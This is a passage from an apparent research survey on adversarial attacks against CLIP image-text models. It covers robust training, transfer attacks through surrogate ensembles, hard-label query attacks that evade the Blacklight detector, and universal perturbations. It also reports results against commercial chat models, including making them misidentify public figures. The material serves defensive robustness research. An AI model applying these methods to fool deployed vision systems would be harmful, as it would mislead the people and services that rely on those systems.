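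Architecture complicates any comparison by size. When trained on ImageNet alone, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 1.7 points under attack, but with LAION-400M, ConvNeXt-L was 3.7 points behind ViT-L/16. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a convolutional one changed robustness significantly. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that, among CLIP backbones fine-tuned on attacked images, ConvNeXt-B was the most robust at judging which images look alike. The size of the text encoder made almost no difference to AdvXL, whose robust accuracy was 62.2% with the base and large versions and 62.3% with the huge one.

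### Adversarial training of CLIP itself

Using a larger CLIP model has helped little when the only adversarial training is fine-tuning after ordinary training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE, the fine-tuning method from *Robust CLIP*, to three encoders. Against perturbations of size 2/255, ViT-L/14 scored 47.6% on ImageNet, ViT-H/14 48.4% and ViT-g/14 41.8%. The first two scores are too close to tell apart with the 1,000 images this test protocol normally uses. The researchers suggest ViT-g/14 did worse because they had to train it with smaller batches.

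*Double Visual Defense* takes the more compute-intensive approach of making CLIP's original training adversarial. Its model, ΔCLIP, is a ViT-H/14 trained to match images with captions while an attacker perturbs the images to disrupt the match. It trained on DataComp-1B with a frozen text encoder, using equal parts original and machine-written captions. Training processed 5.12 billion images at 112 by 112 pixels, then 512 million at 224 by 224 and 128 million at 336 by 336. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

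Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 after fine-tuning with TeCoA or FARE at 4/255. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent under the two APGD attacks at the same budget.

| Model | ImageNet | Cars | Flowers | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | Mean of 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 42.5 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 29.7 | 6.5 | 25.0 |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 35.4 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 27.2 | 11.1 | 23.8 |
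| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 60.0 | 88.0 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 5.0 | 54.6 |

ΔCLIP's lead is largest on datasets unlike ImageNet. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfit to ImageNet, the only dataset used for their adversarial training. Clean accuracy supports this. On photographs of cars, FARE lowered it from 77.9% to 63.8% and TeCoA lowered it to 37.8%, while ΔCLIP reached 91.7%. But on ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP's clean accuracy was only 46.1%, compared with 70.8% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

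The comparison can't isolate the cause of the difference, because ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder, a higher resolution, other captions, an additional captioning loss and a larger final training budget. Encoder size alone probably doesn't explain it, since ViT-H/14 gained little over ViT-L/14 with FARE. Resolution probably contributes a few points at most. In figures that Wang, Li and colleagues collected for a ConvNeXt-L, testing at 320 by 320 pixels instead of 224 by 224 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 57.7% to 59.4%. With an L2 budget of 2, the same change raised it from 47.0% to 56.2%, because a fixed L2 budget allows less change per pixel when the image has more pixels.

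The most plausible main cause is therefore the much larger and more varied set of attacked training images, which fits the AdvXL results. Testing this more firmly would require adversarially training the same encoder on datasets of several sizes. Under attack, ΔCLIP's accuracy on cars fell only from 91.7% to 88.0%, a remarkably small loss for a task with many similar classes. Running the rest of AutoAttack, especially Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would help check whether the 88.0% figure is too high.

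## Do adversarial images made on one CLIP model fool another?

Adversarial images made on one CLIP model do fool others when the changes are large enough. If each pixel value can change by up to 16/255, an attacker with two public CLIP models can reduce the average accuracy of six other CLIP models on pet photographs from about 91% to 8%, without using those six models' weights. The attack seems to transfer much less at 1/255 or 2/255, although changes that small are enough to make CLIP's accuracy collapse under a white-box attack.

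The attacker computes an adversarial image on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and shows it to the victim, the model they want to fool. If the image fools the victim too, the attack has transferred. *X-Transfer Attacks* points out that a transfer attack doesn't require a long series of queries to the victim, which would cost money and might look suspicious.

### Why a perturbation transfers

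Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's margin with respect to the pixels, and $g_v$ the gradient of the victim's. The attacker moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of $g_s$. On a linear estimate, the victim's margin then falls by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i g_{v,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})=\varepsilon\,(2p-1)\,\|g_v\|_1$$

where $p$ is the share of $\|g_v\|_1$ that comes from pixel values at which the two gradients have the same sign. With the victim's own gradient, $p$ is 1 and the fall is as large as possible. If the signs agree only by chance, $p$ is 0.5 and the attack does nothing.

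If $p$ is 0.55, the factor $2p-1$ is 0.1, so the attacker needs ten times the white-box budget. A white-box attacker could flip the photograph of a dog with a margin of 0.04 using one brightness step, whereas this attacker would need about ten. The estimate becomes rough over ten steps, but it shows how a slight agreement between two models can be too little to flip an image at 1/255 but enough at 16/255.

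Raising the loss further on the surrogate doesn't necessarily help the attack transfer, because some of the gain may come from quirks that the victim doesn't share. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an attack that alters both an image and its caption. An extra round of caption changes made the pair match less well on the surrogate, but lowered the success rate against a CLIP victim from 35.7% to 32.4%.

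### What raises transfer

The techniques that help all make the perturbation depend less on one model's response to one exact input. Momentum does this over time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual formula, in which the attacker keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients and follows its sign instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

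$$m^{(t+1)}=\mu\,m^{(t)}+\frac{\nabla_z\mathcal{L}(z^{(t)})}{\|\nabla_z\mathcal{L}(z^{(t)})\|_1}$$

With $\mu=1$, every earlier gradient counts as much as the current one, so directions that recur add up and those that appear only once tend to cancel.

Random resizing changes the image slightly before each gradient calculation. Without it, a perturbation may depend on exactly where the edges of a vision transformer's patches fall. Random crops have a similar purpose. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attacks multimodal chat models through CLIP surrogates, and its average success rate rose from 71.7% to 81.4% with ten crops instead of three.

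An ensemble computes the loss on several surrogates at once, which favours changes that work on all of them. *One Attack to Fool Them All* reaches its 81.4% success rate with three CLIP models, and between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two. Even with one surrogate, it beats an earlier method that succeeds 46.2% of the time with three, so its success doesn't depend only on the number of surrogates.

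Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked large ensembles of up to 30 image classifiers and found that when they simply averaged the models' gradients, the gradients increasingly cancelled out and the attack stalled. They avoided this with an optimiser that favours directions the models have in common.

A label-free objective helps mainly because the attacker doesn't need a list of classes, so the attack may fool any classifier that relies on similar features. Inkawhich and colleagues also found that adding a small label-free term to a targeted attack made it transfer better.

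### The choice of surrogate

In 2023, Inkawhich and colleagues combined all these techniques in the main early measurement of transfer between CLIP models. They used eight models, three from OpenAI (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) and five trained on LAION's public image-text data. Three of the LAION models are transformers (ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14), and the other two use ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture. The attack used no labels and ran for 20 steps at 16/255, with momentum of 1 and a 50% chance of resizing at each step.

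The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent, averaged over the models in the pool that were not surrogates. ImageNet-20 and ImageNet-100 contain 20 and 100 of the ImageNet classes. DINOv2 is an image encoder that Meta trained without text.

| Surrogate | Oxford Pets | Food101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images, all eight models) | 90.6 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 88.0 |
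| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 49.9 | 17.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 46.1 | 13.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 57.6 | 19.7 | 69.6 | 56.0 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 31.6 | 13.6 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 19.4 | 7.2 | 45.2 | 30.2 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 39.8 | 26.6 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| The same two and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 20.5 | 10.4 |

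How well the attack transfers depends heavily on the surrogate. On pets, the victims keep more than half of their accuracy against images made on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but less than a fifth against images made on LAION's ViT-H/14. Accuracy is lowest on food, where the classes are all dishes, and highest on the 20 ImageNet classes. As with white-box attacks, a model is more likely to still predict the true label after a label-free perturbation when there are few classes.

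The victims differ slightly between rows because a surrogate can't be its own victim, but this hardly affects the result. Six models were victims in both the OpenAI ViT-L/14 and LAION ViT-H/14 rows. Their average accuracy on pets was 57.6% on images made with the OpenAI model and 18.0% on images made with the LAION model. For the six victims of the two-model ensemble, the average was 15.1% with ViT-H/14 alone as the surrogate, 7.9% with both models and 4.0% after adding DINOv2.

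Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that ViT-H/14 is the best single surrogate because of its size, but size can't be the whole explanation. The largest of OpenAI's three models, ViT-L/14, is the worst surrogate, while LAION's ViT-L/14, which has the same architecture, does far better. The attack also worked less well on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 itself, which still labelled 7.0% of pets correctly despite white-box access, so running only 20 steps may explain part of its weakness as a surrogate.

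In black-box tests, the surrogate and the victim have often learned from the same images, which may make the attack work better than it would against an unfamiliar model. Five of the eight models here were trained on LAION data, so the results could overstate how well attacks from the LAION surrogates transfer. But LAION's ViT-H/14 was also a better surrogate than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 against OpenAI's models. Images made on ViT-H/14 reduced accuracy on pets to 24.3% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 9.6% for its ViT-B/16, compared with 59.6% and 42.6% for images made on ViT-L/14.

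Similar architecture seems to matter more than shared training data. Images made on LAION's ViT-B/32 reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on pets to 3.6%, although the two models were trained on different data. The same images reduced accuracy to 27.6% on LAION's ViT-L/14 and 64.5% on LAION's larger ConvNeXt. An attacker who can guess the victim's architecture can therefore make much more effective images by using a similar model.

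### ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and other encoders

The two ConvNeXt models were the hardest to fool because all the CLIP surrogates were transformers. On adversarial images made with the two-model ensemble, their accuracy on pets was 10.6% and 19.7%, compared with between 3.3% and 6.0% for the four transformer victims. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest including different architectures in the ensemble.

Inkawhich and colleagues also tested victim models that were not trained to match images with text. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and SWAG on images with rough labels. Each needs a classifier on top, so they used either a linear probe or a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. The next table shows percentage accuracy on pets at 16/255.

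| Surrogate | DINOv2 ViT-L/14, linear | DINOv2 ViT-L/14, nearest neighbour | SWAG ViT-L/16, linear | SWAG ViT-L/16, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two LAION CLIP models | 38.1 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| Two CLIP models and DINOv2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The classifier on top makes almost no difference, as expected if the attack has already changed the features. The training method matters more. Attacks made on CLIP models damage DINOv2 much less than attacks made on a smaller DINOv2, but they work about as well against SWAG as attacks made on a smaller SWAG. All these backbones were frozen, whereas Liu, Liang and colleagues study transfer between CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from CLIP.

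Adversarial images made on an original CLIP model may fool newer encoders less often. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, reports rounded, preliminary success rates of 82% on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper treats these figures as indicative only. They suggest that the attack depends only partly on CLIP's particular embedding space.

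### How much survives at small budgets?

Inkawhich and colleagues varied the perturbation budget on pet images and found that white-box attacks often needed only about half the budget to match the damage of black-box attacks at 16/255. At 8/255, the attack still severely damaged all three victim models they compared, including a ConvNeXt. Random noise of 16/255 had little effect.

That ratio of two understates how much an attacker loses without the weights, because it compares the same label-free attack on different victim models. A white-box attacker can choose a stronger attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the class prompts to reduce the ImageNet accuracy of a LAION ViT-H/14 to 0.0% at 2/255. If black-box attackers need 8/255 for comparable damage, lacking the weights means they need a perturbation at least four times as large.

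Few direct measurements of transfer exist for zero-shot classification at 4/255 or less. The closest evidence comes from image-text retrieval, where the model finds the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Ren, Zhao and colleagues ran ten-step PGD at 2/255 on two CLIP models, a transformer and a convolutional network. They counted an attack as successful if it displaced a match that had ranked first.

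On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the attack on the transformer broke 69.6% of the matches from image to caption, but the same images broke only 5.8% on the convolutional model. On COCO, the figures were 83.9% and 9.1%. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. Images made on the convolutional model broke 0.7% of the transformer's matches on Flickr30k and 5.6% on COCO.

At this budget, the attack loses roughly nine tenths or more of its effect when the target model has a different architecture. The test used plain PGD without the techniques that improve transfer, and transfer between a transformer and a convolutional network is hard. Two ViT-B/32 models would probably share more of the weakness. The small-budget collapse therefore seems to be mostly a white-box result, though whether this holds for near-identical models is unknown.

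The same study reports that its own attack succeeds 55.6% of the time when transferred from the transformer to the convolutional model at 2/255. That attack also replaces a word in the caption, and an older method that changes one word and leaves the image untouched succeeds 30.4% of the time. An attacker on a zero-shot classifier normally can't edit the class prompts, so these combined rates are weak evidence of how well adversarial images transfer on their own.

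Keeping the choice of model secret may not provide much protection either. Inkawhich and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded zero-shot classifiers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in June 2023 and found that a few accounted for far more downloads than the rest. An attacker who guesses the right model has its exact weights, and can then fool it by changing pixels by only one or two brightness steps.

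### Transfer toward a chosen label

Targeted transfer is harder because the victim model has to make a particular mistake. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, measured targeted and untargeted success on four commercial or open chat models current in spring 2026. They made 90 attacked images by altering photographs of ten public figures to match photographs of one another. To do this, they ran PGD for 15,000 steps on an ensemble of public CLIP models, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

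The chat models failed to name the right person in 84.4% to 95.6% of cases, but they named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2). The first range would include any vague answers or refusals, so the second is better evidence that the attacker controls the output.

Success also depended on whether the two people shared attributes such as gender. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern among general image pairs. On all 12 chat models it tested, the pairs for which the attack succeeded were slightly more alike before the attack. This doesn't prove that similarity causes success, but choosing similar pairs could still inflate the reported success rate.

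An attacker can compensate to some extent by adding surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked 100 images at 8/255 toward five classes, such as "cat" and "ship", using between 1 and 64 ordinary image classifiers. Success on seven other classifiers grew roughly as

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the victim and the target. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, until the rate approaches 100%. The surrogates and victims had all learned from ImageNet, as Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the same growth might not hold for an unrelated victim. With CLIP encoders as surrogates, however, they report over 90% success against GPT-4o, a chat model whose weights are private.

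Inkawhich and colleagues measured targeted transfer to zero-shot CLIP only for images that started as noise. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave the attacker's chosen label to 77.8% of these images on pets and 94.0% on ImageNet-20. The rate would probably be lower for photographs, because the perturbation would also have to override the true class.

Whether an attack transfers to another model can depend on which mistake it is meant to cause. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) used CLIP ViT-B/32 features to make adversarial images with a budget of 8/255, then tested them on a ResNet-18 that distinguishes real photographs from generated images. Among images the detector had classified correctly before the attack, 45 of 117 generated images were then classified as real, but none of 122 photographs were classified as generated. One other photograph was classified as generated, but the detector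 had made the same mistake before the attack, so counting it would have overstated transfer.

### Generators guided by CLIP

Running thousands of steps on each image is slow for an attacker with many images. The strongest version of *One Attack to Fool Them All* takes about 245 seconds per image. The attacker can instead train a neural network, called a generator, that turns a photograph into an adversarial image in a single pass. Unlike a universal pattern, the generator's perturbation depends on the photograph.

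Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, use CLIP to guide such a generator, mainly so that its images transfer to classifiers and datasets it has not seen. They first tune a prompt on ImageNet and then freeze it, along with CLIP and an ordinary surrogate classifier. The generator learns from two losses. One moves the surrogate's middle-layer features away from those of the clean image, because middle layers tend to be more alike across architectures than final outputs. The other uses CLIP:

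$$\|\phi(z)-t_c\|_2^2+\max\big(0,\;a-\|\phi(z)-t_y\|_2\big)^2$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is CLIP's embedding of the attacked image, $t_y$ is the text embedding of the true class, and $t_c$ is that of a wrong class. All three embeddings have length 1. The method chooses the wrong class by drawing 16 classes at random and taking the one least similar to the clean image. The first term pulls $\phi(z)$ toward $t_c$, and the second pushes it away from $t_y$ until the distance between $\phi(z)$ and $t_y$ reaches $a$.

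Because of the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings, a photograph and its correct prompt typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, which corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2-2\times0.3}\approx1.18$. If $a$ is smaller than this distance, the second term is zero from the start for a typical photograph, and only the pull toward the wrong class remains.

Yang, Jeong and Yoon report an improvement of 4.65 percentage points over GAMA, an earlier generator that also used CLIP. Their new loss accounted for 1.87 points and the tuned prompt for the rest. CLIP's features therefore seem to contain directions that other classifiers share, which fits the transfer from CLIP to SWAG and DINOv2. The CLIP loss also trains the generator to fool the CLIP model that guides it, but fooling that model is a white-box attack and doesn't show transfer to other CLIP models.

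### Learning from the victim's answers

An attacker who can query the victim model doesn't need a surrogate. Queries reveal more when the victim returns scores instead of only a label. With scores, an attacker can get much closer to the perturbation size a white-box attack needs than with transfer. In the 2024 benchmark by Wang, Jia and colleagues, the score-based attack NES needed a median perturbation of two to three brightness steps for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16.

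An attacker who sees only the label learns from each query whether the image still gets the right class. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a plus or minus sign to every pixel value and searches for the smallest step in that direction that changes the label. It then flips the signs of groups of values and keeps the flips that allow a smaller step. The initial pattern of signs imitates the frequencies in the photograph, and the attack treats neighbouring values with the same sign as one unit. For an ImageNet photograph, this reduces about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units.

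The attack targeted a zero-shot ViT-H/14 trained with the CLIPA recipe. The images came from ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed from varied angles. The perturbation budget was 0.05, or about 13/255. The table shows the percentage of 200 images on which each attack fooled the model within a given number of queries. ADBA was the strongest earlier method in most of the comparison.

| Queries allowed | Liu, Zhang and colleagues | ADBA |
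|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.0 | 20.5 |
| 1,000 | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| 3,000 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| 15,000 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

The test excluded images that the model already misclassified. The model's clean accuracy on ObjectNet is 77.4%, so including those images would have given every attack a success rate of over 20% from the start, but several attacks scored 0% within ten queries. The new attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet in fewer queries, with 66.0% success within 100 queries and 97.5% within 1,000. This doesn't show that CLIP is more robust, because the datasets differ.

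A service can try to detect attacks by looking for series of nearly identical queries. Blacklight, a defence that does this, detected at least 95% of the earlier attacks on an ordinary ViT-B/32. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to their queries, Blacklight detected none of their attacks, which still fooled the model on 43% of images within 100 queries.

Surrogates can also reduce the number of queries. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, study attacks that estimate a gradient by testing random directions. For $q$ directions and $d$ pixel values, their formula for the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

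$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

For a 224 by 224 image, a gradient estimated from 200 random directions has a similarity of only 0.03 to the victim model's gradient, and reaching 0.1 takes about 2,400 directions. A surrogate whose gradient has a similarity of 0.1 to the victim's provides as much information before any queries. Ma, Xu and colleagues combine surrogate gradients with random directions and use queries to estimate how much weight to give each surrogate, so a poor surrogate does little harm.

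## Can one perturbation fool CLIP on most images?

A single pattern, added unchanged to every image, can remove about three quarters of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, even on CLIP models that the attacker didn't use to compute it. Researchers call such a pattern a universal perturbation. It needs a much larger budget, typically 12/255, than a perturbation tailored to one image, but once the attacker has computed it, attacking a new photograph takes only one addition per pixel value, with no gradients or access to any model.

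### One pattern for all images

The idea is older than CLIP. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern $\delta$ that changes the label $k(x)$ of most images $x$:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr_x\big[k(x+\delta)\neq k(x)\big]\ge 1-\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of images on which the attacker accepts failure. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time and skips any on which the current pattern already fools the classifier. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image across a class boundary, adds that change to the pattern and clips the result back into the budget.

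With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. A pattern made from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of the labels from one network, GoogLeNet. These rates include changed labels on images that the network had already misclassified.

For CLIP, the attacker can take an objective from the per-image attacks and average it over images. The untargeted and targeted versions are

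$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(x))\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t_c))\big]$$

where $t_c$ is a text of the attacker's choice. At each step, the attacker adds the same $\delta$ to a batch of images, averages the gradients and moves $\delta$ by their signs.

### What the images must have in common

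Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the margin for image $x$. On a linear estimate, the largest average fall in the margin that one shared pattern can cause is

$$\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_x[g(x)]\big\|_1$$

whereas perturbations tailored to each image can cause an average fall of $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\|g(x)\|_1$. If the gradients of two images have opposite signs at some pixel value, they cancel in the first expression but not in the second. With unrelated gradients, almost everything would cancel over thousands of images. A universal pattern can therefore succeed only if there are directions in pixel space that lower the margins of many images at once.

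The agreement needn't be strong, because a larger budget can make up for weak agreement, as with transfer between models. Closing the dog photograph's margin of 0.04 takes a gradient with an L1 norm of 10.2 with a budget of 1/255, but only 0.85 with 12/255. If the gradient for a typical image has a norm of 10.2, a shared part one twelfth as large would be enough at 12/255.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for these shared directions in CaffeNet, an early convolutional network. They computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images, then found the 100 directions that best summarised those perturbations. A random combination of these directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole pixel space and 85% for their optimised pattern. So the directions that matter for different photographs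 overlap heavily, but they must still be combined carefully to make a good pattern.

A network can also have more than one such pattern. Five patterns for GoogLeNet, computed from the same images in different orders, had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.1. Recognising one pattern would therefore not stop an attacker who computes another.

### AdvCLIP, ETU and C-PGC

The first universal attack designed for CLIP, *AdvCLIP*, used a small patch rather than a faint pattern. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to turn fixed random noise into the patch, which they pasted into the bottom right corner of every image. One part of the loss moves the patched image's embedding away from those of the original image and its caption. This was not enough on its own, so a second part disturbs which images lie near one another in the embedding space. They attacked classifiers trained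 on top of five OpenAI encoders, using a patch computed on the same encoder each time, and accuracy fell by more than 55 points on average.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) introduces ETU (Effective and Transferable Universal Adversarial Attack), which creates a pattern that covers the whole image, with a budget of 12/255. The pattern is meant to work also on models the attacker doesn't have. ETU repeatedly cuts out a random piece of the pattern, enlarges it to the full image size and trains it to disrupt the embedding by itself. This makes the pattern depend less on interactions between distant regions, which may be peculiar to one model. ETU also varies the training images by blending two crops of the same photograph and mixing in a little of another photograph.

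Both additions help the attack transfer but slightly weaken it on the surrogate. The next table shows the percentage of correct first-ranked captions on COCO that a pattern made on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 displaced. The simple version only pushes image embeddings away from their original positions.

| Victim | Simple version | ETU |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (the surrogate) | 95.5 | 93.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.9 | 78.6 |
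| ResNet-101 | 50.3 | 72.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 40.8 | 45.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 35.2 | 43.5 |

The patterns were computed from images in another collection, Flickr30k, without using the COCO photographs. ETU's success rates on Flickr30k are less informative because they were measured on the same images used to compute the patterns.

*One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP's own training loss to attack it. The method, C-PGC, trains a generator to pull each perturbed image towards captions that don't fit it and push it away from those that do. For the wrong captions, it draws a random batch and picks the ones farthest from the image. On ALBEF, another model that matches images and text, the white-box attack's success rate on caption retrieval was 90.1% with the farthest captions and 61.9% with random ones. C-PGC also replaces one word in each caption, so its published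 retrieval rates don't measure the effect of the image pattern alone.

### X-Transfer's pool of surrogates

*X-Transfer Attacks* uses a simpler loss than any of these methods but far more surrogates. It minimises the average cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings, as in the untargeted objective above. The loss only compares embeddings from the same encoder, so the attacker can average it over encoders with different architectures and embedding sizes.

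Computing gradients on dozens of encoders at every step would be expensive, so X-Transfer uses only a quarter of the pool at a time: 4 out of 16, 8 out of 32 or 16 out of 64. It chooses them with a rule for multi-armed bandits, the problem of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Encoder $i$ gets the score

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

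where $R_i$ is a running average of the loss on that encoder, $n_i$ is the number of times the method has selected it, and $n$ is the total number of selections. A high $R_i$ means that the encoder still gives similar embeddings to clean and perturbed images, so the pattern has not yet fooled it. The second term favours encoders that the method has rarely tried.

After 4,000 selections, which take 1,000 steps with a pool of 16, an encoder selected 100 times gets a bonus of 0.41, and one selected 500 times gets 0.18. The second encoder ranks higher only if its average similarity exceeds the first one's by more than 0.23. After scoring the encoders, X-Transfer averages the loss over the top group and moves every value of the pattern by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers this average loss. It makes one pass through ImageNet in batches of 1,024 images, or about 1,250 steps, and keeps the pattern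 within 12/255.

The test used nine victim models, none of them in the pools. Five were OpenAI's ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The other four were larger or newer models trained with the SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP recipes. The table gives the relative fall in zero-shot accuracy (a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%), averaged over all nine. For comparison, it includes Meta-UAP, an older method whose pattern comes from three ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

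| Pattern | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Food | ImageNet | Cars | STL10 | Scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | 0.9 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| ETU | 70.2 | 86.5 | 71.1 | 47.1 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 31.0 | 49.8 |
| Meta-UAP | 79.3 | 93.4 | 73.5 | 46.0 | 30.9 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 50.8 |
| C-PGC | 63.7 | 82.9 | 70.2 | 51.3 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 28.2 | 37.9 | 51.6 |
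| X-Transfer, 1 surrogate | 72.7 | 88.3 | 72.3 | 49.9 | 31.2 | 26.3 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 86.6 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 74.8 | 56.0 | 52.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 69.2 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 86.9 | 97.6 | 88.6 | 78.7 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 87.6 | 97.8 | 89.4 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.6 |

The average understates how much the pool helps, because the first three datasets leave little room for improvement. If a model with 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 gave every image the same answer, its accuracy would drop to 10%, a relative fall of 89%. The pool of 64 reaches 87.6%. On the other five datasets, the average fall is 31% with one surrogate and 66% with the pool of 64.

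AdvCLIP's 3.1% is far below the 55 points in its own evaluation, but the two tests differ. Zhou and colleagues attacked the same encoder they had used to compute the patch, with trained classifiers on top. Here the patch had to work on other encoders with zero-shot prompts. The patch evidently depends on details of a single encoder.

Meta-UAP does about as well as ETU and C-PGC even though it was developed without CLIP. This suggests that CLIP and ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to perturbations in some of the same directions, and that the special losses in ETU and C-PGC help little against a CLIP model that wasn't used to make the perturbation.

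### The pool or the selection rule?

The loss-based score that guides encoder selection in *X-Transfer Attacks* appears to contribute less to the attack's success than the paper claims. In the paper's own comparison, choosing encoders at random from a pool of 16 gave an average fall of 66.9%, 18.5 points more than using one surrogate. Choosing them with the score-based bandit rule added another 2.3 points, for an average fall of 69.2%.

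Choosing encoders at random works because the expected gradient of a randomly chosen encoder equals the average gradient of the whole pool. Each step is noisier, but the noise largely averages out over more than a thousand steps. Even using one encoder per step gave results close to using all 16, and it took 0.3 days on a graphics card instead of 8.

But a large pool doesn't help every loss. With ETU's loss and the same pool of 16, the average fall was 48.2%, slightly below the 49.8% ETU achieved with a single surrogate. X-Transfer's loss, which simply compares embeddings, seems to be part of what makes the pool useful.

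Doubling the pool from 32 to 64 models added only two points, perhaps partly because the larger pools contain fewer independent models than their sizes suggest. For example, they include three pairs of checkpoints saved one epoch apart in the same training run. Some victims are also closely related to models in the pool of 64. One victim is EVA-CLIP's E/14 model trained on LAION-2B, and the pool contains a "plus" version trained on the same data. OpenAI's five models are a fairer test of transfer to unfamiliar training data, because no model in the pools was trained on OpenAI's private dataset.

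The choice of images matters less than the choice of encoders. Computing the pattern on COCO instead of ImageNet reduced the average fall from 69.2% to 65.4%. As with per-image attacks, patterns made on transformers transferred to convolutional models better than the reverse, and the bandit rule mostly selected transformers.

### Steering every image to one text

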